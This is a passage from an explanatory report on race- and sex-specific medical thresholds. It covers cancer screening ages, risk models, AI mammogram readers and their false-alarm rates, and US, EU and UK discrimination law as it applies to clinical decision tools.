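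In 2024 the task force recommended a mammogram every two years from 40 to 74 for all women. Using modelling, it estimated that starting at 40 instead of 50 would prevent 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women, and 1.8 more per 1,000 Black women. A common age of 40 removes most of the disagreement about Black women, who are now advised to start at least as early as Chen and colleagues proposed. It remains unclear whether Asian and Hispanic women, whose risk at 40 is much lower, benefit enough from starting then to outweigh the false alarms and unnecessary biopsies. Starting them later would spare many of them those harms but could look like a denial of care.

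### PSA tests for Black men

Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein that the prostate releases into the blood. Cancer raises its level, but so do harmless enlargement and infection. About three in four people with a raised level do not have cancer. In the UK, about 1 in 4 Black men get prostate cancer during their lives, compared with 1 in 8 White men.

In November 2026 the American Cancer Society (2026) recommended yearly PSA tests for Black men from 45 to 69, and tests every two years for men of average risk from 50 to 69. The level that triggers further tests is 3.0 nanograms per millilitre up to the age of 69 and 6.5 from 70 to 74. Race therefore changes the recommended starting age and frequency of testing, but not the cut-off.

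The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the four British governments, came to a different conclusion in March 2026. *Screening for prostate cancer* (2026) advises against screening all men, and against targeted screening of Black men or of men with only a family history of cancer. It recommends a PSA test every two years from age 45 to 61 for men who have both a harmful BRCA2 variant and a family history of breast, ovarian, pancreatic or prostate cancer. The UK government accepted this advice in *Major expansion of research and treatment for prostate cancer* (2026), and the programme should begin in 2027.

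The committee rejected screening for men in general because it expects more harm than good, and for Black men because it says it does not know whether the same is true. The large trials included too few Black men to show whether the disease progresses differently in them or whether they gain as much from screening. The committee acknowledges that this failure to include them "entrenches existing inequalities". There is better evidence that cancers start younger and are more aggressive in men with BRCA2 variants and a family history. The committee is therefore willing to use different rules for different groups when it has data on them.

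### Twice the cancer and twice the overdiagnosis

Black men's higher risk does not by itself justify screening them, because overdiagnosis can rise with risk too. Suppose that screening 1,000 men of average risk prevents 2 deaths and leads to 10 overdiagnoses. In a group with twice as many cancers of the same kind, screening 1,000 men prevents 4 deaths and leads to 20 overdiagnoses. Both groups have five overdiagnoses for each death prevented. Screening therefore helps both groups if preventing one death is worth more than five overdiagnoses and harms both if it is worth less, with twice the effect in the higher-risk group.

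Higher incidence improves only part of the balance between screening's benefits and harms. The number of deaths prevented doubles, while the burden of tests and false alarms on men without cancer stays about the same. For the larger harm, unnecessary treatment, it matters more whether Black men's cancers are more dangerous or start earlier. The charity Prostate Cancer UK estimates that Black men have about double the risk of both getting the disease and dying from it, as one would expect if the cancers were simply more common.

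The committee's model, which researchers in Sheffield built to simulate dozens of screening schedules, needed an assumption about whether prostate cancer is more aggressive in Black men. *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* explains the researchers' choices. The version for public consultation assumed, from American data, that Black men's cancers were more aggressive. Experts objected that Black Americans may have more advanced cancer at diagnosis because they have trouble paying for care, which would not apply in the same way to the National Health Service. The final version, described by the UK National Screening Committee (2026), assumed that Black men's cancers were no more or less aggressive than other men's, which lowers the estimated benefit of screening Black men.

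The model valued a year of life in perfect health at £20,000 and subtracted the costs of screening and treatment. For Black men, the result was positive in some scenarios and negative in others. The consultation version estimated that with yearly tests from age 55 to 60, about 44% of the cancers found in Black men would be overdiagnoses. Treatment can do these men lasting harm. Six years after surgery or radiotherapy, 36% to 50% of men have erectile problems and 5% to 13% cannot control their bladder.

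Critics of the decision think it relies too much on past practice. Prostate Cancer Research (2026), a charity, points out that doctors now usually monitor slow-growing cancers instead of treating them, and that the share of men with low-risk disease who had surgery or radiotherapy fell from 16% in 2018–19 to 7%. This is a strong argument because overdiagnosis does far less harm when it doesn't lead to treatment. The committee answers that its model already includes modern scans and recent patients' quality of life, and that more than half of men who start with monitoring have radical treatment within 15 years. That figure comes from men diagnosed many years ago, so it may be too high for men diagnosed today.

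Frank Chinegwundoh, a urologist in London, raises a different objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to final recommendation from the UK National Screening Committee*, arguing that men can decide for themselves whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Men differ widely in how they weigh incontinence against a longer life, and a common threshold doesn't account for that. But an official invitation is also a recommendation, and nobody yet has the figures Black men would need to decide for themselves. Men in the UK can already ask their doctor for a PSA test, mainly from the age of 50.

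The American and British positions differ mostly on whether PSA screening is good for men at all. Over 23 years in the longest European trial, screening prevented one death from prostate cancer for every 456 men invited and raised diagnoses by about 30%. The American Cancer Society considers that worthwhile now that doctors can avoid many biopsies and treatments. If it is right, the case for screening Black men follows easily, since they die of prostate cancer more often. The British committee thinks screening does the average man more harm than good, so it needs evidence that Black men differ in some way other than having more cancer.

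The age at which prostate cancer starts may be the most useful difference between the groups. In the British model, overdiagnosis rises with age, and at 60 half of the cancers that screening finds are overdiagnosed. If prostate cancer starts earlier in Black men, shifting the whole screening period earlier would suit them better than adding years. The American guideline starts screening Black men five years sooner but stops at 69 for both groups, so Black men have 25 yearly tests while men of average risk have about 10 tests.

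### Trials and models

No published trial appears to have randomised people between a race-specific screening rule and a common one. The closest is TRANSFORM, a British prostate cancer trial that began in November 2025 and may include up to 300,000 men. According to the Institute of Cancer Research's *First men invited to take part in most ambitious prostate cancer trial*, it accepts men from age 50, or from 45 if they belong to a group with poorer outcomes, such as Black men. The trial uses the lower age as an entry criterion and does not randomise it.

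What they do randomise, in the first stage, is the test. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Trial of Randomised Approaches for National Screening FOR Men (TRANSFORM)*, lists four options and a control group:

- a PSA test, with a fast MRI scan at 3.0 ng/mL or more;
- a PSA test, with a scan at 1.0 ng/mL or more;
- a scan for everyone;
- a saliva test for inherited risk, with a scan for men at raised risk.

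Comparing PSA cut-offs of 3.0 and 1.0 ng/mL could in principle show whether the best cut-off differs between Black men and others. At least one in ten invitations in this stage go to Black men. If the stage succeeds, researchers will invite all eligible Black men aged 45 to 74 to the second stage, with up to £18 million of new public money. Prostate Cancer UK's *Answering your questions about the expansion of our groundbreaking TRANSFORM trial* (2026) states that this is not a decision to screen Black men. Men who join can expect closer monitoring than usual, but they also accept the risk of overdiagnosis before anyone knows whether screening helps them.

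The committee expects data from TRANSFORM within three years, and it will keep the Sheffield model open for that period so that the modellers can add them. Early results will show how many dangerous and harmless cancers each test finds, but some uncertainty will remain because the effect on deaths will take more than ten years to appear.

The American WISDOM breast screening trial randomised about 28,000 women to yearly mammograms or to a schedule based on their genes, family history and other risk factors. Advanced cancers were no more common under the risk-based schedule. Race was only one input to the risk estimate, and most of the participants were White, so the trial provides little evidence for or against a separate rule for Black women.

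Models fill the gap because they can compare dozens of starting ages and screening intervals, more than any trial could test. They can also be accurate where there are data to check them against. The Sheffield model almost exactly reproduced the European trial's 23-year results, which appeared only after the model was built. But that trial took place in a mostly White population, so the match does not show whether the model is accurate for Black men.

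For groups missing from the trials, a model's results mostly reflect its assumptions. Young and colleagues assumed that scans reduce lung cancer deaths by 20.4% in every ethnic group. *Evaluation of Prostate Cancer Screening Strategies in a Low-Resource, High-risk Population* used two models of PSA screening in the Bahamas, and both assumed that men of African descent benefit as much as the mostly White men in the trials. *Prostate Cancer Foundation Screening Guidelines for Black Men in the United States* draws on three randomised trials for men of average risk, but only on observational studies and models for Black men. A model cannot show that the benefit is the same across groups, but it can show that an earlier start would be worthwhile if it is, and how far the benefit could fall before an earlier start stopped being worthwhile.

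### Bowel cancer and badly recorded family history

American guidelines used a race-specific age threshold for bowel (colorectal) cancer screening, then dropped it. In 2009 American gastroenterologists advised Black people to start screening at 45 and others at 50, because Black Americans get the disease more often and younger. As cases rose among younger adults of all races, guidelines lowered the starting age to 45 for everyone. The American Cancer Society kept that age in 2026, although it notes that the evidence for a net benefit is stronger from 50, according to NEJM Clinician's *An overview of Colorectal Cancer Screening* (2026). The change ended the difference in starting age between the groups but added five years of screening for people at lower risk.

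Race also matters in models that estimate a person's risk of bowel cancer, because of differences in family history data rather than biology. Having a parent or sibling with the disease raises a person's risk, but families with less access to doctors have fewer diagnoses to report, and clinics record family history less reliably for Black patients.

Suppose that in two groups, one White and one Black, 20 of every 100 people have a relative who has had a particular cancer. These 20 people have a 6% risk of the cancer, and everyone else has a 2% risk. Clinics record the family history of all 20 in the White group but only 10 in the Black group. A White person with no recorded family history then has a 2% risk. Of every 100 Black people, 90 have no recorded history. Of those 90, 80 have a 2% risk and 10 have a 6% risk, so their average risk is 2.4%. A model without race gives people with no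 recorded history in both groups the same estimate, between 2% and 2.4%, and so underestimates the average risk of the Black patients among them. Adding race corrects the average, although the two groups are biologically identical.

In a 2024 study of 77,836 adults from the same southern American cohort that Potter and colleagues used, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson found that reported family history predicted bowel cancer better for White than for Black participants. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved its predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

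This is a stronger justification for using race in a risk score than an appeal to unexplained differences, because the cause is known. But like other group averages, the corrected estimate of 2.4% is slightly too high for 80 of the 90 patients and far too low for the other 10. Asking patients carefully about their relatives would correct both errors. If recording improves, the adjustment becomes too large, so somebody has to keep re-estimating it.

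In 2023, Khor and colleagues studied a later decision, how closely to follow patients after treatment for bowel cancer. They used records of 4,230 patients in southern California to predict whether the cancer would return, and compared models with and without race and ethnicity. Among patients whose cancer returned, the model without race and ethnicity classed 12.0% of Hispanic patients and 3.1% of White patients as low-risk. When race and ethnicity were included, the figures were 9.2% and 7.9%.

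The gap nearly closed, partly because the model missed fewer Hispanic patients but mainly because it missed more White patients. There were so few recurrences that the 95% intervals for the Hispanic patients, 6.0% to 18.6% before and 3.9% to 14.9% after, largely overlap. Predicted and observed risk also agreed more closely, which is better evidence for including race. More elaborate versions that used a separate model for each group were no fairer, probably because some groups were too small.

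### AI that reads mammograms

Software that reads mammograms scores how suspicious each examination looks, and clinics normally apply the same cut-off to every woman. As with the chest X-ray models, scores can be higher in one group than in another, and then more healthy women in that group have further tests.

In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues tested one commercial program on 3D mammograms from 4,855 American women without cancer, including large numbers of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic women. The odds of a false alarm were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for White women, and 0.7 times as high for Asian women. Age made a larger difference. Compared with women in their fifties, the odds were 1.9 times as high for women aged 71 to 80 and 0.6 times as high for those aged 41 to 50. The program also estimates the risk of cancer in the coming year, and these estimates gave more false alarms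 for women with extremely dense breasts, whose tissue can hide tumours.

Because none of the women had cancer, the study cannot show whether the program also finds more cancers in Black women. If it does, a higher cut-off for them would reduce false alarms but miss tumours. To choose separate cut-offs, researchers would need the observed cancer rate at each score in each group. Screening yields about 5 cancers per 1,000 examinations, so collecting even 100 cancers in one group would take about 20,000 examinations. Separate cut-offs for age and breast density are easier to justify. They are also easier to build, because every clinic knows the woman's age and software can measure density from the image.

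The largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening took place in Sweden and included about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues reported its final results in The Lancet in January 2026. For half the women, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For the other half, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms.

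The trial can show little about race because the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. Even if they had, the numbers would be too small for most groups. The difference of 6.7 percentage points is based on 420 cancers in one half of the trial and 355 in the other, so its margin of error is about 6 points either way. For a group with a tenth of those cancers, the margin would be about 19 points, and AI could seem to help or harm that group by chance alone. Comparisons by age and breast density are possible, but they also become uncertain when the cancers are split into several bands. The trial was also limited to one AI program and one region of Sweden. American clinics that record race could check the same kind of software on their own patients by linking each score to the cancers that doctors find over the next two years.

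## What the law allows

A hospital that uses different cut-offs for women and men treats patients differently because of a protected attribute, which American lawyers call disparate treatment. A single cut-off may miss more illness in one group than in the other. Lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule harms one protected group more than another.

Trying to avoid disparate impact can lead to disparate treatment. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the US Supreme Court held that doing so was itself disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

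### Troponin limits and screening ages under each heading

Under sex-specific troponin limits, a reading of 30 ng/L counts as heart injury in a woman but not in a man. A man with that reading can complain of disparate treatment, on the ground that his doctors ignored it because of his sex. Under a uniform limit, sex doesn't affect anyone's result, but a woman whose troponin has risen to 22 ng/L gets no diagnosis. She can complain of disparate impact, because the shared limit misses heart damage mainly in women.

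The choice between race-specific and uniform screening ages raises the same two complaints. Suppose a clinic follows the American Cancer Society and invites Black men for PSA tests from 45 and other men of average risk from 50. A White man of 46 gets no invitation because of his race. If the clinic instead invites everyone from 50, the men whose cancers it finds too late will more often be Black.

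In 1978, American agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a hiring test is suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. No law applies this rule to cancer screening, but it is a useful benchmark for the size of a gap. Under the old pack-year rule for lung scans, the eligibility rate of Black participants in one cohort was 71% of the White rate. The 2021 rule raised the ratio to 83%, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Among people who went on to develop lung cancer in Potter and colleagues' study, however, the ratio under the 2021 rule was 78%, which is below the threshold.

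Showing a gap is also only the first step in a disparate-impact case. The organisation can defend its rule by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose, and the challenger then has to propose an alternative that serves that purpose as well with a smaller gap. A challenger to the pack-year rule could propose screening people who have smoked for at least 20 years, and the defender would reply that this nearly doubles the false positive rate for Black participants.

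### Race and sex under the American Constitution

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment binds state governments, including state hospitals, and the Supreme Court holds the federal government to the same standard. Courts review racial classifications most strictly. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that its use of race is narrowly tailored to that interest. As part of the tailoring test, courts ask whether a rule that doesn't use race would work. A classification by sex must be substantially related to an important government objective.

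In Craig v. Boren (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a sex-specific age threshold that the state had defended with statistics. Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 and men at 21, citing data that 2% of men aged 18 to 20 were arrested for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. The Court found the link between sex and drunk driving too weak to justify the law, although the men's rate was 11 times the women's.

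In Craig v. Boren (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that set a higher age for buying beer for men than for women, partly because only 2% of young men had been arrested for drunk driving. That reasoning fits awkwardly with medical thresholds, since screening often makes sense at risks below 2%. But Oklahoma restricted men's freedom because of how a few of them behaved, whereas sex-specific troponin limits rest on a physical difference that laboratories have measured in healthy people. In United States v. Virginia (1996), which opened a state military college to women, the Court demanded an "exceedingly persuasive justification" for treating the sexes differently but accepted that physical differences between them are real and lasting. In United States v. Skrmetti (2025), on hormone treatment for minors, it added that a law does not trigger stricter review merely by mentioning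 sex, particularly in medicine.

Sex-specific troponin limits would therefore very probably survive a legal challenge. Evidence that they improve women's health is still missing, and heart size would be a better guide than sex, but the law does not require a rule that distinguishes by sex to be the best available.

Using race could be unlawful if a better guide is available. Using years of smoking gives most of the benefit that a race-specific pack-year limit would add, and a cystatin C test provides most of the correction that the kidney equation made with race. A state hospital that used race in either case would struggle to show that it needed to. An earlier starting age for PSA tests in Black men has a better chance of surviving a legal challenge, because nobody has yet found a measurement that explains their higher risk. But the evidence that they gain more from earlier tests comes from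 observational studies and models.

The legal limits depend partly on who adopts the rule. The American Cancer Society is a private charity, so its advice is not an act of government. But most private insurers must cover, at no charge to the patient, the services that the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends. In Kennedy v. Braidwood Management (2025), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement because the health secretary supervises the task force. If the task force set different screening ages by race, federal law would make free screening depend on race, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny.

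### Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard

In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had discriminated unlawfully by considering applicants' race. Unlike North Carolina, Harvard is private, but it accepts federal money, so it is subject to Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The Court treats Title VI as banning what the Equal Protection Clause bans. Nearly all American hospitals take federal money through Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance schemes, so the ruling matters to them too.

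The Court did not consider clinical algorithms or screening guidelines, and it did not say that racial classifications are always illegal. It named two interests that its earlier cases had accepted as compelling: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent danger to life in prisons, such as a race riot. A lawyer defending a race-specific screening age would try to extend the safety interest to cancer deaths, but no Supreme Court decision settles whether that would work.

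Some of the Court's objections apply to medicine more easily than others. It criticised the universities' racial categories as crude, for example because "Asian" covers both South and East Asians. The Boston emergency data on Brazilian and other patients support the same criticism of risk scores. The Court also said that the universities' goals were too vague to measure, whereas researchers can estimate how many deaths earlier mammograms prevent. Finally, it objected that the programmes had no end point, but a risk score can have one if its developers re-estimate the race term and drop it when it stops improving predictions.

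The Court also stressed that admissions are zero-sum, since a place given to one applicant is lost to another. The same is true of donor kidneys, but much less so of mammograms or statins, where treating one patient seldom prevents a doctor from treating the next.

### Lower courts on race in treatment

In Mitchell v. Washington (2016), the federal Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals considered a doctor's refusal to give hepatitis C drugs to a Black man held in a state commitment centre, partly because the drugs worked less often in Black patients. The court held that the strictest standard of review applied and that the state had offered no compelling justification. The doctor did not have to pay damages, because the law on using racial statistics in treatment had not been clear.

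Mitchell's case matters because average response to those drugs did differ between racial groups. Under the single-threshold argument, a lower expected benefit is a reason to raise the treatment threshold, but the court still required the state to justify applying a group average to one man. The decision binds courts only in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers.

During the pandemic, New York State told doctors to count non-White race or Hispanic ethnicity as a risk factor when they allocated scarce COVID-19 antiviral drugs. Two White men sued. The courts dismissed the case, Roberts v. McDonald, because neither man had shown that the guidance had harmed him, so they never decided whether the guidance was lawful. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, but Justices Alito and Thomas wrote that any new attempt to ration treatment by race would deserve prompt review.

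Retired American football players challenged the use of race-specific norms in 2020. Doctors who assessed claims under the National Football League's concussion settlement could compare Black players' cognitive test results with lower norms for Black people. Under those norms, a Black player needed a lower score than a White player to count as impaired and receive money. A judge dismissed the suit on procedural grounds in 2021 and sent the parties to mediation, where they agreed to drop the racial norms. The agreement did not establish whether using them had been illegal.

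### Section 1557 and decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, applies more broadly than Title VI. It bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued rules under it that include a provision on "patient care decision support tools", section 92.210 of title 45 of the federal regulations. *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, by the law firm Manatt, lists what that term covers: flowcharts, formulas, calculators, screening and eligibility tools, and software. The provision therefore covers a printed troponin flowchart as well as an AI model.

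The provision, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, has three parts. The first bans discrimination through such tools. The second imposes an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to find tools whose inputs measure race, sex or another listed characteristic. The third requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it finds. All three have applied since 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance* (2025).

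The provision does not ban race or sex as an input. The law firm Crowell & Moring's guide, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, explains that HHS declined to prescribe remedies and judges each complaint separately. HHS may consider the hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as its developer intended, and whether it has a process for evaluating tools. HHS gave the kidney equation as an example, and according to National Law Review, a hospital could stop using the race-adjusted version or set a protocol for its use.

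A hospital with sex-specific troponin limits would have to list its troponin protocol as a tool that uses sex. The hospital's reason for having two limits, that healthy women have less troponin than healthy men, would probably satisfy the duty, especially now that the international definition of a heart attack requires them. A hospital that added race to its statin decisions would need to show more, including that the change improved calibration for Black patients and altered enough decisions to matter.

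The duty to search covers only tools that explicitly use a protected attribute, which leaves a large gap. The care-management algorithm that predicted cost, for example, did not use race. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but the hospital has no specific duty to look for violations.

Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025, in Tennessee v. Kennedy, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rules that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A Federal Register notice (2026) lists the sections that the court struck down. Section 92.210 is not among them, and the notice states that the other provisions "remain in force". In June 2026, HHS promised to keep enforcing the protections against discrimination by race, age and disability, and the remaining protections against sex discrimination.

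HHS's civil rights office does not appear to have announced any enforcement case about a decision tool. Its announcements in the summer of 2026, listed in *OCR News Releases & Bulletins*, included ransomware settlements and rule changes. The office has instead used Section 1557 against racial preferences. In September, HHS (2026) announced a finding that Duke University's medical school had violated both Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions.

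### The end of disparate impact under Title VI

Until July 2026, HHS's Title VI regulations covered disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. In Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact rules issued under Title VI, and it treated Title VI itself as forbidding only intentional discrimination. Patients could still complain to HHS, which could investigate and ultimately withdraw funding.

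In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) changed its Title VI regulations that December and the Department of Commerce (2026) followed in April. HHS announced its own final rule on 23 July 2026. It took effect the next day, without the usual period for public comment. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, describes the main provisions that HHS removed:

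- a ban on methods of running a programme that have a discriminatory effect;
- a requirement that organisations which had discriminated by race take action to overcome the effects;
- permission to give race special consideration in order to reach groups that a programme was not serving adequately.

Removing the ban on discriminatory effects weakens any complaint about a race-blind tool such as the care-management algorithm. The other two deletions affect race-conscious rules. A clinic that invited Black men for earlier PSA tests could once have cited the provision that allowed efforts to reach an underserved group, but now has to rely on the general law.

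HHS argues that liability for unequal results pushes organisations to treat people differently by race, and warns of the "intentional use of race and racial balancing" to remove disparities (quoted in Brossi and Crossan, 2026, *Holland & Knight Health Dose*). The Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, objected to the Justice Department's earlier version, arguing that Title VI bans "discrimination" without limiting the word to intent. The foundation is right about the wording, but lower courts have to follow the Supreme Court's narrower reading. Sandoval left open whether an agency may write regulations that go further than the statute, and HHS has now chosen not to.

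Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and HHS says it will still treat statistical disparities, along with other facts, as evidence of intent. Such evidence may help prove a case against a health system that keeps a tool because it underestimates Black patients' illness, but it helps much less if managers knew of the gap and kept the tool because it was cheap. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), the Supreme Court held that intent means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it.

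It is unclear how far Section 1557 fills the gap. Its regulations, as posted on eCFR, require hospitals to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, which no longer mention effects. But under the same regulations, those prohibitions do not limit Section 1557's general ban on discrimination. HHS limited its July rule to Title VI, so a lawyer could argue that the general ban, and the ban on discrimination through decision tools, still cover disparate impact by race. However, courts have mostly read Section 1557 as taking its standard for each protected characteristic from the older civil rights laws, which for race means proof of intent. No court appears to have ruled on the question since the July change.

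Under the current federal rules, nearly all the legal risk comes from using separate cut-offs for Black and White patients. A hospital that uses PREVENT would need a slightly lower cut-off for Black patients to treat both groups at the same real heart risk. That would classify patients by race, and the hospital could face a complaint or a lawsuit. A single cut-off would leave some Black patients without a worthwhile recommendation but carry little risk under Title VI, so cautious hospital lawyers will tend to recommend it regardless of the calibration data.

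### Cut-offs in hiring tests

Employment law is far more explicit about cut-offs. In the 1980s the US Employment Service ranked job applicants by percentile within their own racial group, so an average Black applicant and an average White applicant both scored 50 even if their raw scores differed. Sex-specific troponin limits are set in the same way, at the same percentile for each sex. Congress banned this scoring practice in employment in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust the scores of a selection test or "use different cutoff scores" by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Because the Act names both methods, an employer cannot avoid the ban on one by using the other.

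Statistical accuracy is not a defence either. The Los Angeles water department charged women about 15% more than men for the same monthly pension because women live longer on average. In City of Los Angeles v. Manhart (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that generalization but ruled the charge illegal because it does not hold for many individual women. A risk score with a sex term applies a group average to individuals in the same way.

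One exception is closer to the use of sex-specific troponin thresholds. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees to do 14, and Jay Bauer sued after doing 29. In Bauer v. Lynch (2016), a federal appeals court held that an employer may set different fitness standards for women and men if the standards reflect physical differences and are equally hard for both sexes to meet. The court set aside a judgment in Bauer's favour and returned the case to the lower court.

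Medical tests have no equivalent of the 1991 ban on group-specific cut-offs in hiring tests, and there is good reason for the difference. Applicants compete for a job, and the employer sets the cut-off for its own benefit. A laboratory limit is supposed to serve the patient being tested, so using the same limit for men and women does not help women if it is wrong for them. The comparison with hiring is fairer for waiting lists and rationed drugs, where patients do compete.

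Employers also face disparate-impact claims because Congress wrote them into Title VII, the employment discrimination statute. The National Law Review notes that the Justice Department's change to Title VI did not affect Title VII's rules. An employer can therefore break the law either by using a biased test or by correcting it with separate cut-offs, so its safest course is to find a better test.

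### The kidney equation and the waiting list

In April 2023, Anthony Randall, a Black man waiting for a kidney in Los Angeles, sued Cedars-Sinai hospital and the organisation that ran the national transplant network. He said he had lost years of waiting time because of the race-adjusted equation, and he wanted to represent other Black patients in the same position. No court appears to have decided whether the race adjustment was unlawful discrimination.

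A patient in Randall's position does not need to prove that anyone wished Black patients harm, because the equation openly multiplied Black patients' results by a different number. The defendants can answer that laboratories across the country used the equation in good faith, and that measured GFR was higher in Black participants at the same creatinine level. Damages may also be limited. In Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller (2022), the Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress under federal anti-discrimination laws that apply to recipients of federal money, so patients would have to prove financial loss.

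The correction of waiting times raises the opposite complaint, that it favours some candidates because of their race, and no court appears to have decided that question either. A defender would call the correction a remedy for specific, identified discrimination, one of the interests that the Supreme Court accepts as a justification for using race. That defence needs evidence that the old equation was illegal and not just inaccurate. A challenger would point out that the network could have based the correction on the calculation in a patient's record instead of on registered race. This alternative makes the present rule vulnerable, although it would help nearly the same people.

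### European Union

The preamble to the EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment of women and men in goods and services states that differences in health care that result from physical differences between the sexes are not discrimination, because the patients' situations are not comparable. Separate troponin or haemoglobin limits for men and women fit that description.

The same directive let member states allow insurers to charge women and men different premiums if accurate statistics supported it. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged this exception, and in 2011 the European Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The Court objected that the exception had no time limit, so unequal premiums could continue indefinitely under a law meant to ensure equal treatment. It did not dispute the statistics. The ruling made young women's car insurance more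 expensive relative to young men's, although women have fewer serious accidents.

A uniform threshold can also break European law. Greece required every applicant to its police school to be at least 1.70 metres tall. Maria-Eleni Kalliri, who was 1.68 metres, sued, and in 2017 the Court of Justice found that the rule disadvantaged far more women than men. It doubted that the requirement was necessary, because a physical test could identify people fit for police work more directly. A hospital that used one troponin limit for everyone could face the same argument, and could reply that the evidence of benefit from separate limits for men and women is weak.

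The EU's 2000 directive on racial equality covers health care and has no general exception for racial distinctions that rest on good statistics, but it allows governments to take positive action to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to race or ethnic origin. An earlier screening age for Black men could qualify, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on a race-specific medical threshold.

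The General Data Protection Regulation treats health data, genetic data and ethnic origin, but not sex, as especially sensitive and bans their use unless an exception applies. The exceptions include medical care, explicit consent and research under safeguards, so a doctor can consider a patient's ancestry. A company has more difficulty using these data to check whether its software works equally well for every ethnic group, and many European hospitals do not record ethnicity.

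The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets developers of high-risk systems, which include much medical software, process sensitive data when it is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other organisations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, a change that needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The permission covers testing but does not authorise developers to set different cut-offs for patients of different ethnic groups.

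### United Kingdom

The Equality Act 2010 distinguishes direct discrimination, which is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact. An organisation can justify an indirectly discriminatory rule as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. It cannot justify direct discrimination by sex or race in this way, although the Act contains specific exceptions.

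Sex-specific limits avoid the problem because the Act compares only people whose circumstances are not materially different. A woman and a man who both have troponin of 22 ng/L are in different circumstances because that reading is more unusual for a woman. The argument is harder to make for race. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, ruled under an earlier Act that immigration officers at Prague airport had directly discriminated against Roma travellers by questioning them more closely. The officers did so because Roma were more likely to claim asylum, and the judges ruled it discrimination even though that generalisation was accurate.

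An earlier screening age for Black men is easier to justify legally than the airport checks, because the Act allows proportionate positive action for people who share a protected characteristic and have different needs or suffer a disadvantage connected with it. Nobody appears to have gone to court to challenge the TRANSFORM trial's lower entry age for Black men. Public bodies must also consider how their decisions affect equality, but this duty does not require a particular result, and the UK National Screening Committee could advise against screening Black men because it lacked evidence of benefit.

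British data protection law lets organisations use ethnic and health data to monitor equality of treatment, provided they do not use it to make decisions about particular individuals. A hospital can therefore test a risk score by ethnic group under this provision, but it needs another legal ground, such as medical care, to use ethnicity in a patient's treatment.

### Where each use stands

| Use | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
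|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-specific limit on a medical test | Accepted practice; no court has ruled on such a limit | Settled: allowed | Accepted practice; no court has ruled |
| Race in a risk score or screening age | Contested; one appeals court demanded a compelling justification for a race-based refusal of treatment | Contested; no ruling from the Court of Justice | Contested; may qualify as positive action; no court has ruled |
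| Race in rationing scarce treatment | Probably forbidden except as a narrow remedy; no final ruling on the merits | Doubtful; no ruling from the Court of Justice | Doubtful; no court has ruled |
| Race-blind tool that works worse for one group | Allowed under Title VI without intent; contested under Section 1557 | Forbidden unless justified | Forbidden unless justified |
| Race-specific cut-offs in hiring tests | Settled: forbidden | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions |
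| Sex-specific insurance premiums | Forbidden in most individual health insurance; often allowed in life insurance | Settled: forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ethnic data to test a tool for bias | Allowed | Allowed under strict conditions | Allowed under conditions |

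## AI systems that advise patients directly

American rules on decision tools mostly bind hospitals and clinics, where a doctor or nurse normally reads a result before anyone acts on it. Some AI systems now deal with patients without a clinician involved. In Utah, software renews prescriptions and has begun to issue new ones, and people in many countries ask general chatbots to explain their test results. In January 2026 OpenAI launched a health version of ChatGPT that can connect to a user's medical records, and said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health.

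### Prescriptions without a visit in Utah

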